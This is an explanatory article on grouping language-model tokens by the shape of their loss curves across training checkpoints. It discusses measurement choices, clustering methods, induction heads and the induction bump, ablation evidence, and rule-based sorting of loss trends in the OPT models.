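# Clustering tokens by the shape of their loss curves across training checkpoints

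## What a token's loss curve is and how curves are grouped

Clustering tokens by their loss curves is a method for studying how a language model learns. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Training adjusts the network's weights over many thousands of steps so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. To follow this process, researchers save copies of the model during training, run each copy on the same test text, and record how well it predicts each token. A token's loss curve is its record across all the copies. Some tokens go from nearly unpredictable to easy to predict within a short stretch of training, many never improve much, and a few improve and then get worse. The method groups tokens with similar curves, in the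 hope that the tokens in a group depend on the same part of the network.

That hope could easily fail, since a model's predictions of two words may improve at the same time merely because the words are equally common. Whether it fails depends largely on what the researchers measure and how they compare the measurements.

### From one prediction to a curve

The per-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. With a base-2 logarithm, it is measured in bits and usually called surprisal. If the model gives the right token a probability of 1/8, the loss is −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 8 bits for 1/256, and 0 bits for a probability of 1. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 possible tokens would have a loss of about 15.6 bits on every token, which is roughly where training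 starts.

Some papers use the natural logarithm, which rescales a curve without changing its shape (3 bits becomes 2.08 nats). Others report perplexity, which undoes the logarithm (3 bits is a perplexity of 8) and so distorts the curve. A fall from 8 bits to 7 takes perplexity from 256 to 128, while a fall from 2 bits to 1 takes it from 4 to 2, so early improvements look much larger than later ones on a perplexity plot.

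A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one point in training. A token's loss curve is its loss at every checkpoint, always measured in the same context. So the word "bank" in a sentence about rivers and the word "bank" in a sentence about loans are two tokens with two curves. The lowest attainable loss is usually above zero, because the context usually doesn't fully determine the next token. For example, even a perfect model could not be sure which word follows "She ordered a".

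What developers normally plot is the aggregate loss, the plain average of the per-token losses over a whole test set:

L(t) = (1/N) × [ℓ₁(t) + ℓ₂(t) + … + ℓ_N(t)]

where ℓᵢ(t) is the loss of token i at checkpoint t and N is the number of tokens. This average usually comes down smoothly, and it can do so even if no single token does. Take 100 tokens, each of which stays at 8 bits until it falls to 2 bits between one checkpoint and the next, and let a different token fall each time. The average starts at 8 and loses 0.06 bits per checkpoint until it reaches 2. On a plot it is a straight slope, though none of the 100 curves ever sloped. If most of the tokens fall early and the rest straggle in later, the average takes on the steep-then-flattening look of a real training run.

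In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on a synthetic problem made of 500 subtasks, some far more common than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the overall loss declined smoothly. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that the same happens with real text, and that the regular decline of the overall loss mainly reflects how many tokens' losses drop at each stage of training.

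A smooth average does not show whether the individual tokens' losses fell gradually or in jumps. The average would have been the same line if the loss on each of the 100 tokens had fallen by 0.06 bits per checkpoint. Only the individual curves can distinguish the two cases. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, recorded curves for a million tokens and found that single tokens often show sudden falls and rises in loss while the loss over the whole corpus declines steadily.

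### The shapes a curve can take

The simplest interesting shape is a drop, in which the loss stays at a high plateau, falls over a limited stretch of training, and levels off at a lower plateau. Drops differ in how far the loss falls, how abruptly it falls, and when. A token's learning time is the point in training at which its loss makes its main drop.

Papers locate that point in different ways. Wang and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve and take its midpoint. Chang and colleagues use the age of acquisition, the step at which a smoothed curve first gets halfway from random guessing to the token's best value. These rules can give very different answers for a token whose loss falls early to 8 bits, stays there, and much later drops to 2. Halfway between random guessing at 15.6 bits and the token's best value of 2 is 8.8 bits, which the curve reaches during the early drop, so the second rule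 ignores the later one.

Many curves are flat. A flat curve at low loss usually belongs to a token that the model has already learned, and one at high loss to a token that it never learns, perhaps because nothing in the context helps predict it. The number of flat curves a study finds depends heavily on when in training its first checkpoint falls. *Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) took an already trained model of about a billion parameters, continued its training on mathematical web pages, and measured the loss on about 320,000 test tokens after every billion training tokens. Loss stayed low for 51% of the test tokens, fell for 26%, rose for 12% and stayed high for 11%. The tokens whose loss stayed low were mostly ones whose loss had already fallen before the first checkpoint. If the study had started from random weights, hardly any tokens could have had low loss throughout, because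 every token's loss would have started near the level of random guessing.

A rise is an increase in loss, and forgetting is a lasting rise after an earlier fall. Chang and colleagues measure forgetting by adding up all the rises along a smoothed curve, from each low point to the next high point. They warn against interpreting forgetting as damage to the model. A model that learns more about the world may rightly give less probability to a word that happens to be the true continuation in one test sentence, so the loss on that word rises while the model as a whole improves.

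Some tokens are relearned. Chang and colleagues found 269 tokens that scored very high on forgetting but ended with very low surprisal, and 92% of these had a sudden rise in surprisal of more than 2.5 bits and later recovered. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) describe a related pattern, double descent, in which the perplexity of some tokens rises and then falls in larger models. They excluded curves that waver too much to fit any category. Such curves are a problem for any scheme of this kind because it is hard to tell whether they reflect several real events or only noise.

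### From curves to clusters

Grouping the curves takes a series of choices, and each of them can change which tokens end up together.

The test tokens are a fixed set from text that the model does not train on, because a fall in loss on training text could just mean that the model had memorized it. Measuring each token's loss at every checkpoint gives a table with one row per token and one column per checkpoint. Chang and colleagues used a million rows per training run, while Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, used 5,000 for a model that adds numbers and 12,600 for a model of English. Clustering tokens means comparing rows. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) compares columns instead, using 10,000 per-token losses as a model's coordinates to plot how whole models move during training, which does not directly show which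 tokens belong together.

The columns depend on which checkpoints exist. A linear schedule saves the model at equal intervals. A logarithmic one saves at equal ratios, say at steps 1, 2, 4 and 8, which puts more checkpoints early in training, when the loss changes fastest. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) combined the two in *Pythia*, a family of public models that many later studies use. They saved each model at the start and after every 1,000 steps, for 144 checkpoints, and added ten more at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. Chang and colleagues instead increased the gap between checkpoints steadily, from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at the end of a million steps, for a total of 222 checkpoints.

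Researchers who did not train a model can use only the checkpoints its developers saved. For the OLMo-2 models, *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) uses 26 checkpoints per model, spaced every 1,000 steps up to step 10,000 and logarithmically after that. No public OLMo-2-7B checkpoint exists before 0.63 billion training tokens, according to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), so the model's loss curves omit anything that happens earlier. Pythia has nine checkpoints after the initial one by that point in training.

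Checkpoint spacing also affects the measured distance between curves, because most distance measures weight every checkpoint equally, however much training separates it from the next. On the Pythia schedule, a token whose loss is low from step 64 onward and one whose loss is low from step 512 onward differ at three checkpoints. So do two tokens whose losses become low at steps 64,000 and 67,000. If the drops are equally large, the distance is the same in both cases, though the first pair of drops is 448 steps apart and the second is 3,000. Drops that fall between the same two checkpoints also look simultaneous even if they were not. Late in Pythia's training, such drops can be almost two billion tokens apart.

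Smoothing comes next, because a single token's loss jitters from one checkpoint to another. Chang and colleagues fit each curve with a generalized additive model, here a smoothed line of 25 joined segments drawn against the logarithm of the training step. Smoothing can also widen a sharp drop and make its timing less clear. This seems to have mattered little for comparisons between curves in their data, since distances between smoothed curves correlated at 0.964 with distances between raw ones. Researchers studying exact synchrony would still want to check the effect of smoothing.

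Researchers then choose what to compare. Kangaslahti and colleagues list the loss itself, the change in loss since the previous checkpoint, and the absolute value of that change. Comparing the loss itself preserves each curve's level, while comparing changes preserves only its movements. Absolute changes also discard direction, so they place a token whose loss falls next to one whose loss rises by the same amount at the same time. Researchers can also rescale each curve, either by stretching it so that its highest value becomes 1 and its lowest 0, or by dividing it by its starting value, as Xia and colleagues do with perplexities.

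If a token's loss only wavers between 5.0 and 5.1 bits, rescaling its curve to 0–1 stretches that jitter over the full range and gives it as much weight as another token's real learning. Setting aside tokens whose loss barely moves before rescaling the rest is a sensible precaution.

The standard distance between two loss curves is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of their squared differences at each checkpoint. Dynamic time warping instead allows the time axis to stretch. It can match one checkpoint on one curve with several on the other, as long as the order stays the same, and it looks for the matching with the smallest total difference. This gives a small distance between curves that rise and fall in the same way, even if they do so at different speeds or at different points in training.

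The last step is to use an algorithm to group the curves by distance. In k-means, the user chooses the number of groups, k, in advance. The algorithm places k centres, assigns each curve to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its curves, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It assigns every curve to a group, even if the curve resembles no other.

HDBSCAN groups curves by density. It measures how far each curve is from its near neighbours, links curves in the densest regions first, and keeps the groups that persist across a wide range of distance thresholds. It determines the number of groups itself and leaves outliers unassigned. The choice between k-means and HDBSCAN depends partly on how orderly one expects the data to be. *SARL* (2026), which clusters the steps of a model's written reasoning rather than loss curves, uses k-means for mathematics,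 where the steps follow a regular progression, and HDBSCAN for open-ended questions, where they vary more.

Kangaslahti and colleagues chose HDBSCAN for loss curves because it can separate outliers and find both tight and loose groups. It still needs a minimum cluster size, which they set to 150 tokens for the addition model and 300 for the English one. If a mechanism helped only 50 of their test tokens, those tokens could not have formed their own cluster, however sharply their curves dropped together.

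### Four tokens at five checkpoints

A small invented example shows how much these choices matter. Here are four tokens with their losses in bits at five checkpoints.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

A and B drop at the third checkpoint, C and E at the fifth. A and C start at 8 bits and end at 2, while B and E start at 4 and end at 1. So there are two natural ways to pair the tokens, by timing or by level, and the data favour neither. The distances between them depend on the treatment:

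| Pair | Raw loss | Change in loss | Scaled to 0–1 | Scaled, then warped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5.92 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 8.49 | 8.49 | 1.41 | 0 |
| A and E | 6.40 | 6.71 | 1.41 | 0 |
| B and C | 11.45 | 6.71 | 1.41 | 0 |
| B and E | 4.24 | 4.24 | 1.41 | 0 |
| C and E | 8.06 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |

On the raw losses, B and E are the closest pair, with a Euclidean distance of 4.24. They differ only at checkpoints 3 and 4, by 3 bits each time, and √(9 + 9) ≈ 4.24. B and E are the two easy tokens, but their losses drop at different times. A and B drop together but are further apart because A's loss is 4 bits higher at the start. The best two-group k-means split puts A, B and E together and leaves C alone, since C has the highest losses for the longest time. This split matches neither of the natural pairings.

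Scaling each curve to 0–1 turns both A and B into 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and both C and E into 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. This pairs the tokens by when their loss drops, but removes all information about the level of the loss. Comparing changes in loss gives the same pairs without scaling, but A and B are still 3 bits apart because A's drop is twice as large as B's.

Time warping on top of the scaling makes all four tokens identical. Each of them is high for a while and then low, and warping doesn't care how long "a while" lasts. It would still separate them from a token that dropped and later climbed back, so it is a fair tool for asking which kinds of movement occur at all. For asking which tokens moved together it is the wrong tool, because it deletes the date. (Warping the raw curves instead would pair A with C and B with E, which is to say by level.)

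These groupings are all valid, but they suit different questions. If a paper reports clusters of "similar" curves without explaining how it scaled and compared them, readers lack most of the information they need to interpret the clusters.

### What a shared drop could mean

Timing gets the most attention in this line of work because of an idea about how networks learn. A mechanism is an identifiable part of the network's computation that a prediction depends on. In most current language models, attention heads are among the usual candidates. For each position in the text, an attention head computes a weight for every earlier position and carries information forward from the positions with large weights. Groups of heads can implement simple procedures. The best-known case is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

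If a network acquires such a mechanism within a short stretch of training, the loss should fall during that stretch on every token that needs the mechanism and stay about the same on other tokens. This suggests a way to discover mechanisms that nobody had thought to look for, by finding tokens whose losses fall together. Kangaslahti and colleagues build on this inference, explicitly assuming that tokens whose losses change in sync rely on the same conceptual breakthrough.

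The losses on A and B both drop at the third checkpoint. The drops may have a shared cause. Perhaps each token is the second half of a name that appeared earlier in its passage, and induction heads formed between the second and third checkpoints. But the model may instead have learned two separate n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. An n-gram model predicts the next token from the previous n−1 alone, by counting what followed them in the training text. A and B might complete different stock phrases that are about equally common in the training data and take about the same number of examples to learn. Their losses would then drop together, even though the model stores the phrases separately and could lose one without losing the other. Frequency certainly plays some part, since both Chang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues find that models learn frequent tokens earlier.

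Tokens that require unrelated skills to predict can also have similar loss curves if those skills take equally long to learn. A chance event during training might also make unrelated curves similar. One of the five models that Chang and colleagues trained had a brief increase in loss about halfway through its million steps, and an event like that could raise the loss on many unrelated tokens at once.

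The inference can also fail in the other direction. A token may depend on several mechanisms that develop at different times, so its curve falls in stages or slopes gradually and matches no single group. Kangaslahti and colleagues note that if two mechanisms develop at the same time, their tokens merge into one cluster. Chang and colleagues raise a more basic problem. A model can reach the same surprisal on the same token at two points in training through different internal mechanisms, for example by using word frequency at first and the meaning of the passage later. The curve may therefore stay flat even when the mechanism has changed completely.

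A cluster of similar curves is evidence of similar timing, similar loss levels or both, depending on how the curves were scaled and compared. The curves alone can't show whether the tokens in a cluster also depend on the same mechanism inside the network or are only alike in frequency and difficulty.

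## The induction bump: tokens that improve when a known mechanism forms

The best evidence that tokens can improve together because of a shared mechanism comes from induction heads, a mechanism researchers already knew about. Language models with more than one layer form these heads within a short stretch early in training, and the aggregate loss drops visibly at the same time. This drop is called the induction bump. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, after following 34 models through training. They did not cluster tokens, but they could find the heads, remove them and change when they formed. This let them test the link between the mechanism and the improvement, which clustering loss curves can only suggest.

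### How an induction head completes a pattern

An induction head continues [A][B] … [A] with [B]. For example, the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeats the name "Dursleys", which Olsson and colleagues' models split into "D", "urs" and "leys". After the name's first occurrence, a model with induction heads can copy "leys" after the next "urs", even if the name never appeared in its training data.

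The procedure takes two attention heads in different layers:

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of B now also carries a record that A came before it.
2. At the second A, the induction head compares the current token with these records. It finds a match at the position of B and gives that position a large attention weight.
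3. The induction head copies B from there and raises B's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

An ordinary model can't do this with one layer, because a head computes each attention weight from only the two positions involved. Without the earlier layer's record, nothing at B's position shows that A came before it.

The rule works for any A and B, and Olsson and colleagues use this to identify the heads. They give the model 25 random tokens, repeated four times, so that no n-gram from the training text can help. The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head pays, at each token, to whatever followed that token in earlier repeats. A second score measures whether the head raises the logits of the tokens it attends to. Heads that score high on both count as induction heads. Neither score uses loss curves on real text, so researchers can determine when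 the mechanism forms without looking at the tokens whose improvement it is supposed to explain.

### The bump and the in-context learning score

Olsson and colleagues use "in-context learning" in a broad sense, for any improvement in prediction that comes from having more context. They measure it by comparing two positions in the test sequences:

score(t) = L₅₀₀(t) − L₅₀(t)

L₅₀₀(t) is the average loss on the 500th token of each sequence at checkpoint t, and L₅₀(t) is the same average for the 50th token. A more negative score means the model predicts later tokens better relative to earlier ones.

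Before the bump, this advantage is less than 0.15 nats. Afterwards it is about 0.4 nats, so the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. More than 75% of the final advantage appears during the bump. In the small models, the bump falls somewhere between 1 and 3 billion training tokens, and the prefix-matching scores rise sharply in the same window. Neither change happens in the one-layer model.

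The score then stays near 0.4 nats for the rest of training, and it is about the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. This is odd, and it shows that we can learn little from a difference between two averages. Losses at both positions keep falling, so the model may be learning new ways to use context while the gap stays constant.

For the larger models, the coincidence in time is also weaker evidence than it looks. Olsson and colleagues saved their small models 200 times at equal intervals, but had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, at doubling intervals. They place the bump in the large models between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In those with up to 16 layers, only one snapshot falls inside that range, at about 4.3 billion tokens, so almost anything else that changed early in training would appear to coincide with the bump.

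The small models have a different complication. Their learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, was still rising over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and this rise overlaps with the start of the bump. The authors also point out that both changes might have a common cause. Perhaps the model learns at this point how to pass information between layers in general, which would make induction heads and several other mechanisms possible.

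### Ten thousand losses per snapshot

To see how the models' predictions changed as a whole, Olsson and colleagues ran every snapshot on the same 10,000 text sequences, each 512 tokens long. They recorded the loss on one randomly chosen token per sequence, using the same tokens for every snapshot. This gave them a vector of 10,000 losses for each snapshot.

They stacked these vectors into one table. For the twelve small models with 200 snapshots each, it has 2,400 rows and 10,000 columns. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the rows differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining difference. Plotting every snapshot on these two directions shows each training run as a path. For models with more than one layer, the path bends sharply during the bump.

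Each point on this plot is a whole model at one checkpoint. The same table also contains the data needed to group tokens. One would take a single model's 200 rows, transpose them so that each token has a row of 200 losses, and cluster those rows.

Each component is a list of 10,000 weights, one per token, so another shortcut is to group tokens by their weights. In an analysis of a single model, tokens with similar weights on the leading components would have loss curves that move in similar ways, apart from what the remaining components capture. This doesn't quite work in the pooled table, where two tokens can get similar weights because deep models predict both better than shallow ones do, even if their losses fall at different times.

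Olsson and colleagues come closest to analyzing individual tokens with what they call the before-and-after vector. They subtract the 10,000 losses at the start of the bump from those at its end and scale the result to length 1. The vector shows which tokens improved, which got worse, and by how much relative to the others. But because it uses only two snapshots, it can't show whether a token's loss fell suddenly during the bump or steadily over a longer period.

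### Removing the heads

The before-and-after vector is much more useful when combined with ablation, which means switching off part of a network and measuring how much worse it performs. Olsson and colleagues ablated the attention heads of their small models one at a time, running more than 50,000 ablations in all. They first ran the intact model and recorded where every head attended. Then they ran it again with one head's output set to zero, while forcing the other heads to keep their recorded attention patterns. This separates what the head contributes to the predictions from any effect it has on where later heads attend.

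For each head h, they calculated

score(h) = v · (losses without h − losses with h)

where v is the before-and-after vector. The score multiplies the two changes for each token and adds up the products. Imagine three tokens whose losses changed by −3, −1 and +2 during the bump, and suppose that removing a head changes them by +2, +1 and −1. Scaling the first list to length 1 and multiplying gives about −2.4. The negative sign means that removing the head partly reverses the bump. It makes the tokens that had improved worse and the one that had worsened better.

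This score is negative for induction heads. This is the paper's strongest result on shared mechanisms because it connects the heads to changes on particular tokens, not just to a point in training. But the score is a sum, so a few tokens with very large changes can dominate it.

In the small attention-only models, which lack the layers that process each position separately (MLP layers), removing induction heads takes away almost all of the in-context learning score, from the start of the bump to the end of training. But removing one head in the six-layer attention-only model also looks like reversing the bump, even though it is not an induction head. In the six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one induction head moves the score in the opposite direction from removing the others.

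Olsson and colleagues grade their own evidence. For the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, their ratings are:

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of the bump | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Moving the bump | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Ablation | Strong | Medium | None |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

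"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence for the weaker claim, that induction heads account for some in-context learning, as strong and causal in small models with or without MLPs, and as medium in large models.

Later work partly fills the gap for larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of removing induction heads from models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on a task of predicting artificial token sequences. The two smaller models fell to chance level, and the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect, which suggests the drop wasn't simply due to losing dozens of heads. Because the sequences were artificial, the result doesn't show how much induction heads contribute on ordinary text.

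### Moving the bump

If induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning, then making them easier to form should make the jump come earlier. Olsson and colleagues tested this with a small change to the architecture. For each position, an attention head computes a key, the vector it uses to decide whether that position is a match. In the modified models, each head mixes the key of every position with the key of the one before:

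new kⱼ = s × kⱼ + (1 − s) × kⱼ₋₁

The model learns a separate value of s, between 0 and 1, for each head. The key at B's position can now contain information about A directly, so the model no longer needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

With this change, one-layer models go through the bump, which ordinary one-layer models never do. Two-layer models go through it earlier than ordinary ones with the same training. The training text and its order were the same, so every word and n-gram was as common as before, and frequency alone can't explain when the jump happens. However, the score averages over many tokens, so an earlier jump doesn't prove that the same tokens improved earlier. The modified keys could also help with other predictions that depend on the previous token.

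Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, moved the formation of induction heads by changing the training settings instead. They varied the batch size B, which is the number of sequences per weight update, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens per sequence. The number of updates before induction heads form is roughly

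U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates for a batch of 16 sequences and about 780 for a batch of 512. The smaller batch therefore needs more updates but fewer training tokens, about 46 million compared with 410 million. The formula's predictions correlate at 0.986 with the observed points in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

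Batch size can shift a drop in a token's loss curve by hundreds of millions of training tokens, though nothing about the token has changed. Aoyama and colleagues also selected training text with more or fewer repeated pairs of tokens. More repetition made the induction heads form more steeply but did not significantly change when they started to form. A study can miss their formation if its checkpoints start too late. Aoyama and colleagues note that the earliest checkpoint of the OLMo models they considered comes after 4 billion tokens, which is probably too late.

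### Five stages in a two-layer model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, place the bump in a longer sequence of changes. They trained a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters for 50,000 steps and divided its training into five stages, LM1 to LM5.

The boundaries come from the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how freely the weights can vary without raising the loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ, so a low λ means that many changes to the weights make little difference to the loss. Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout training and put a boundary wherever its curve briefly levelled off. They looked for what the model had learned in each stage only after setting the boundaries.

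| Stage | Steps | Change in test loss (nats) | Change in λ | What develops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common n-grams, use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |

By the end of LM1, the model's predictions are within 0.3 nats of the best possible match to the frequencies of bigrams (two-token sequences) in the training text. During LM2, it gets better at predicting common n-grams of three and four tokens. To check that this was more than general improvement, Hoogland and colleagues compared the loss on the last token of 1,000 common n-grams with the average loss at the same position in ordinary text. The model also begins to use its positional embeddings, which encode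 each token's position, during LM2. Before then, setting them to zero makes almost no difference.

The two heads that later become induction heads start to read from first-layer heads near the beginning of LM2, thousands of steps before their behaviour visibly changes. In LM3, two first-layer heads increasingly attend to the previous token. In LM4, the induction heads' prefix-matching scores rise and the in-context learning score improves. LM3 and LM4 account for only 13% of the fall in loss over the five stages, so induction heads, although the best-understood mechanism, explain a modest part of what the model learned.

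Hoogland and colleagues also coloured the tokens of sample texts by how much the logit of the correct token rose or fell during a stage. In LM1, the gains appear on second halves of words, as in "ab/out", "te/ll" and "strugg/le". In LM2, they appear on longer sequences such as "L/in/ux" and "h/on/or/able". Across LM3 and LM4, predictions improve within "D/urs/ley", but only after the name has appeared once in the passage.

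These samples are hand-picked and have no counts. For the first two stages, they also don't show whether tokens improve at different times because the mechanisms differ or because some tokens are more common. "About" is much more common than "Linux", so a model might learn it earlier even if it learned both in the same way. In the Dursley example, the name's frequency in the training text is the same for its first and second appearances in a passage, so a gain on only the second has to come from the context.

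### Which tokens improve at the bump

Olsson and colleagues examined individual tokens in the *Harry Potter* paragraph and found that most of the loss changes during the bump involve repeated text. The loss on "leys" in a later "The Dursleys" falls sharply. The loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" rises, because "Dursley" followed both earlier instances of "Mrs" and the model now predicts it again. The same mechanism causes both changes, but nearly any clustering of the raw curves would separate the two tokens. Olsson and colleagues present the paragraph as an anecdote, and it is an imperfect test because the training data included internet books and may well have contained this one.

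Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that 31.7% of 41.7 billion training tokens complete a pair that appeared earlier in their context. When they also counted pairs of merely similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a space before it, the share rose to 52.5%.

They then trained a billion-parameter model with exact repeats left out of the loss, and the usual sudden change disappeared. At step 5,000, this model could continue a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, against 93.7% for a normally trained model. A control model with the same number of randomly chosen tokens left out reached 93.5%, so the effect came from leaving out the repeats rather than from computing the loss on fewer tokens.

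In the most direct test of the tokens, Şahin and colleagues recalculated the difference between the 50th and 500th tokens for the normally trained model, using only cases in which copying could predict neither. The model shows no sudden shift on these tokens. The sharp improvement at the bump therefore seems to occur mainly on tokens that the model can copy, as expected from the mechanism.

The 31.7% figure is useful as a baseline. If about a third of the tokens in a cluster complete an earlier pair, the cluster is no richer in such tokens than ordinary text, and the repetition is no evidence that induction heads produced the cluster. The figure is not the share of tokens that improve at the bump, because many repeated pairs are phrases like "of the", which a model can predict well from bigram frequencies long before it has induction heads.

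Many of the tokens that improve seem to follow plain bigram rules, such as "leys" after "urs". A model could start learning these rules at the first training step, without induction heads, so it is unclear why the tokens improve when induction heads form. Either the model is copying the pair from earlier in the passage, or it is learning rarer bigrams at about the same time, perhaps because parts of the network have finished learning something else.

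Comparing first and later appearances of the same pair would separate these explanations. A stored bigram should help every time, including the first, whereas copying can only help once the pair has occurred. The "D/urs/ley" sample and the timing in Hoogland and colleagues' model both fit copying. Their model matches bigram frequencies most closely around step 900, long before its induction heads form. But their score averages over ordinary text, so it could easily miss rare pairs learned later. A token's identity therefore doesn't determine which mechanism predicts it, and two occurrences of the same pair may belong in different clusters.

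Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or other units of meaning. When they removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have repeated word for word. A model may therefore use either kind of head, or both, to predict a repeated word in meaningful text.

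Şahin and colleagues also tested their models on 34 in-context learning tasks, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples. When the examples did not contain the answer, the model trained without repeats averaged 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%, and both acquired the ability at similar points in training. With ordinary examples, the model trained without repeats averaged 19.5% and the normal model 20.6%. These main results come from one training run per condition, but they suggest that the bump marks the arrival of copying more than of in-context learning in general.

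### When one component waits for another

The loss may drop suddenly because the prediction requires several components to work at once. Improving one component helps little while the others are still poor, so learning would start slowly and speed up as the components begin to support each other. This would produce an S-shaped curve, and it is a simpler explanation than a special phase of training.

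Two numbers are enough to show this. Suppose that a model has to learn a and b so that their product is 1, with the loss ½(1 − ab)². Under gradient descent, which moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, they change at these rates:

- a changes at the rate b(1 − ab)
- b changes at the rate a(1 − ab)

When either a or b is near zero, the other hardly moves. If both start at 0.01, the loss takes about 3.1 units of training time to fall by a tenth, then only another 1.8 units to reach a tenth of its starting value. With a single number and the loss ½(1 − a)², there is no plateau. The loss falls by a tenth after 0.05 units and reaches a tenth of its starting value after about 1.15.

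An induction head fits this description well. It is useful only if an earlier head supplies information about previous tokens, and supplying that information helps little until a later component uses it. The same reasoning applies to the earlier stages of Hoogland and colleagues' model, since predicting from several preceding tokens requires knowing their order, and n-gram predictions improve as the model starts to use its positional embeddings. The stages may therefore reflect which components depend on which, whether or not the geometry that λ measures plays a causal role. Hoogland and colleagues describe the link between the stages and the geometry as suggestive.

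Under the waiting explanation, an S-shaped loss curve is less informative for clustering. The shape suggests that a prediction needed several components but doesn't identify them. Losses on different tokens may also drop together because the predictions all needed the same missing component, even if they also need different ones. For example, previous-token information could help both with copying a name and with completing a stored three-token phrase. Removing the previous-token head would then harm both predictions, while removing the induction head would harm only the first.

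Skills that share no component can also be linked in time. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a "Domino effect", in which a network begins to learn one skill just after it has finished learning another. Its example is a small network trained on two independent tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. In a language model, a similar effect could make the time at which one group of tokens improves depend on another group, even if the two share no mechanism.

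## Sorting tokens by fixed rules: stagnant, falling and rising loss

The studies of induction heads looked for tokens that depend on a known mechanism. Xia and colleagues and Lin and colleagues instead started with the tokens and sorted their loss curves into a few classes, using preset thresholds rather than clustering. These classes are easy to define and to compare between models, but the thresholds can only separate curves by the features they are applied to.

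### Three trends in six models

Xia and colleagues studied OPT, a family of language models from Meta, in six sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All six trained on the same 300 billion tokens and split text into tokens the same way, so every model could be tested on the same tokens. The main test set has 102,350 tokens from Project Gutenberg books. Text from Wikipedia and subtitles gave similar patterns.

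They chose a starting checkpoint j, for example 10% of the way through training. They then divided each token's perplexities from that point on by its perplexity at j and fitted a straight line:

PPLᵢ / PPLⱼ ≈ α + β(i − j)

Here i is the number of the checkpoint. The classes are:

- **Upward:** β is positive and statistically significant (p < 0.05). Xia and colleagues describe these tokens as being forgotten.
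- **Downward:** β is negative and significant. The model is still learning these tokens.
- **Stagnated:** β is not significant, and the token's first and last perplexities are both within 5% of its average. Xia and colleagues describe these tokens as already learned.

The average is a geometric mean, which corresponds to the average loss, so the 5% margin is about 0.07 bits in either direction.

These criteria cover only about 60% of the tokens. Xia and colleagues plot the share of tokens in each class but don't list the numbers. As the starting point moves later in training, the stagnated share grows and the other two shrink.

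The criteria differ in strictness. A trend needs no minimum size, so a tiny drift counts if it is steady enough. A stagnated token's loss has to start and end within 0.07 bits of its average, which ordinary fluctuations can easily prevent. The loss has little room to fluctuate on a token that the model predicts almost perfectly, so the stagnated class probably favours easy tokens, even though the rule ignores the level of the loss. On inspection, most stagnated tokens were prepositions, determiners, punctuation and continuations of words.

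Significance also depends on the number of checkpoints, which ranges from 18 for the 13- and 30-billion-parameter models to 36 for the smallest. A slight trend is easier to detect with 36 points than with 18, so the shares are not strictly comparable across model sizes.

The other 40% or so of the tokens behave differently in different models. With a start at 10% of training, their average curve shows a slight double descent in the three smaller models and falls or stays flat in the three larger ones. With a start at 40%, only the smallest model shows the double descent. Each model has its own set of leftover tokens, which alone may explain these differences.

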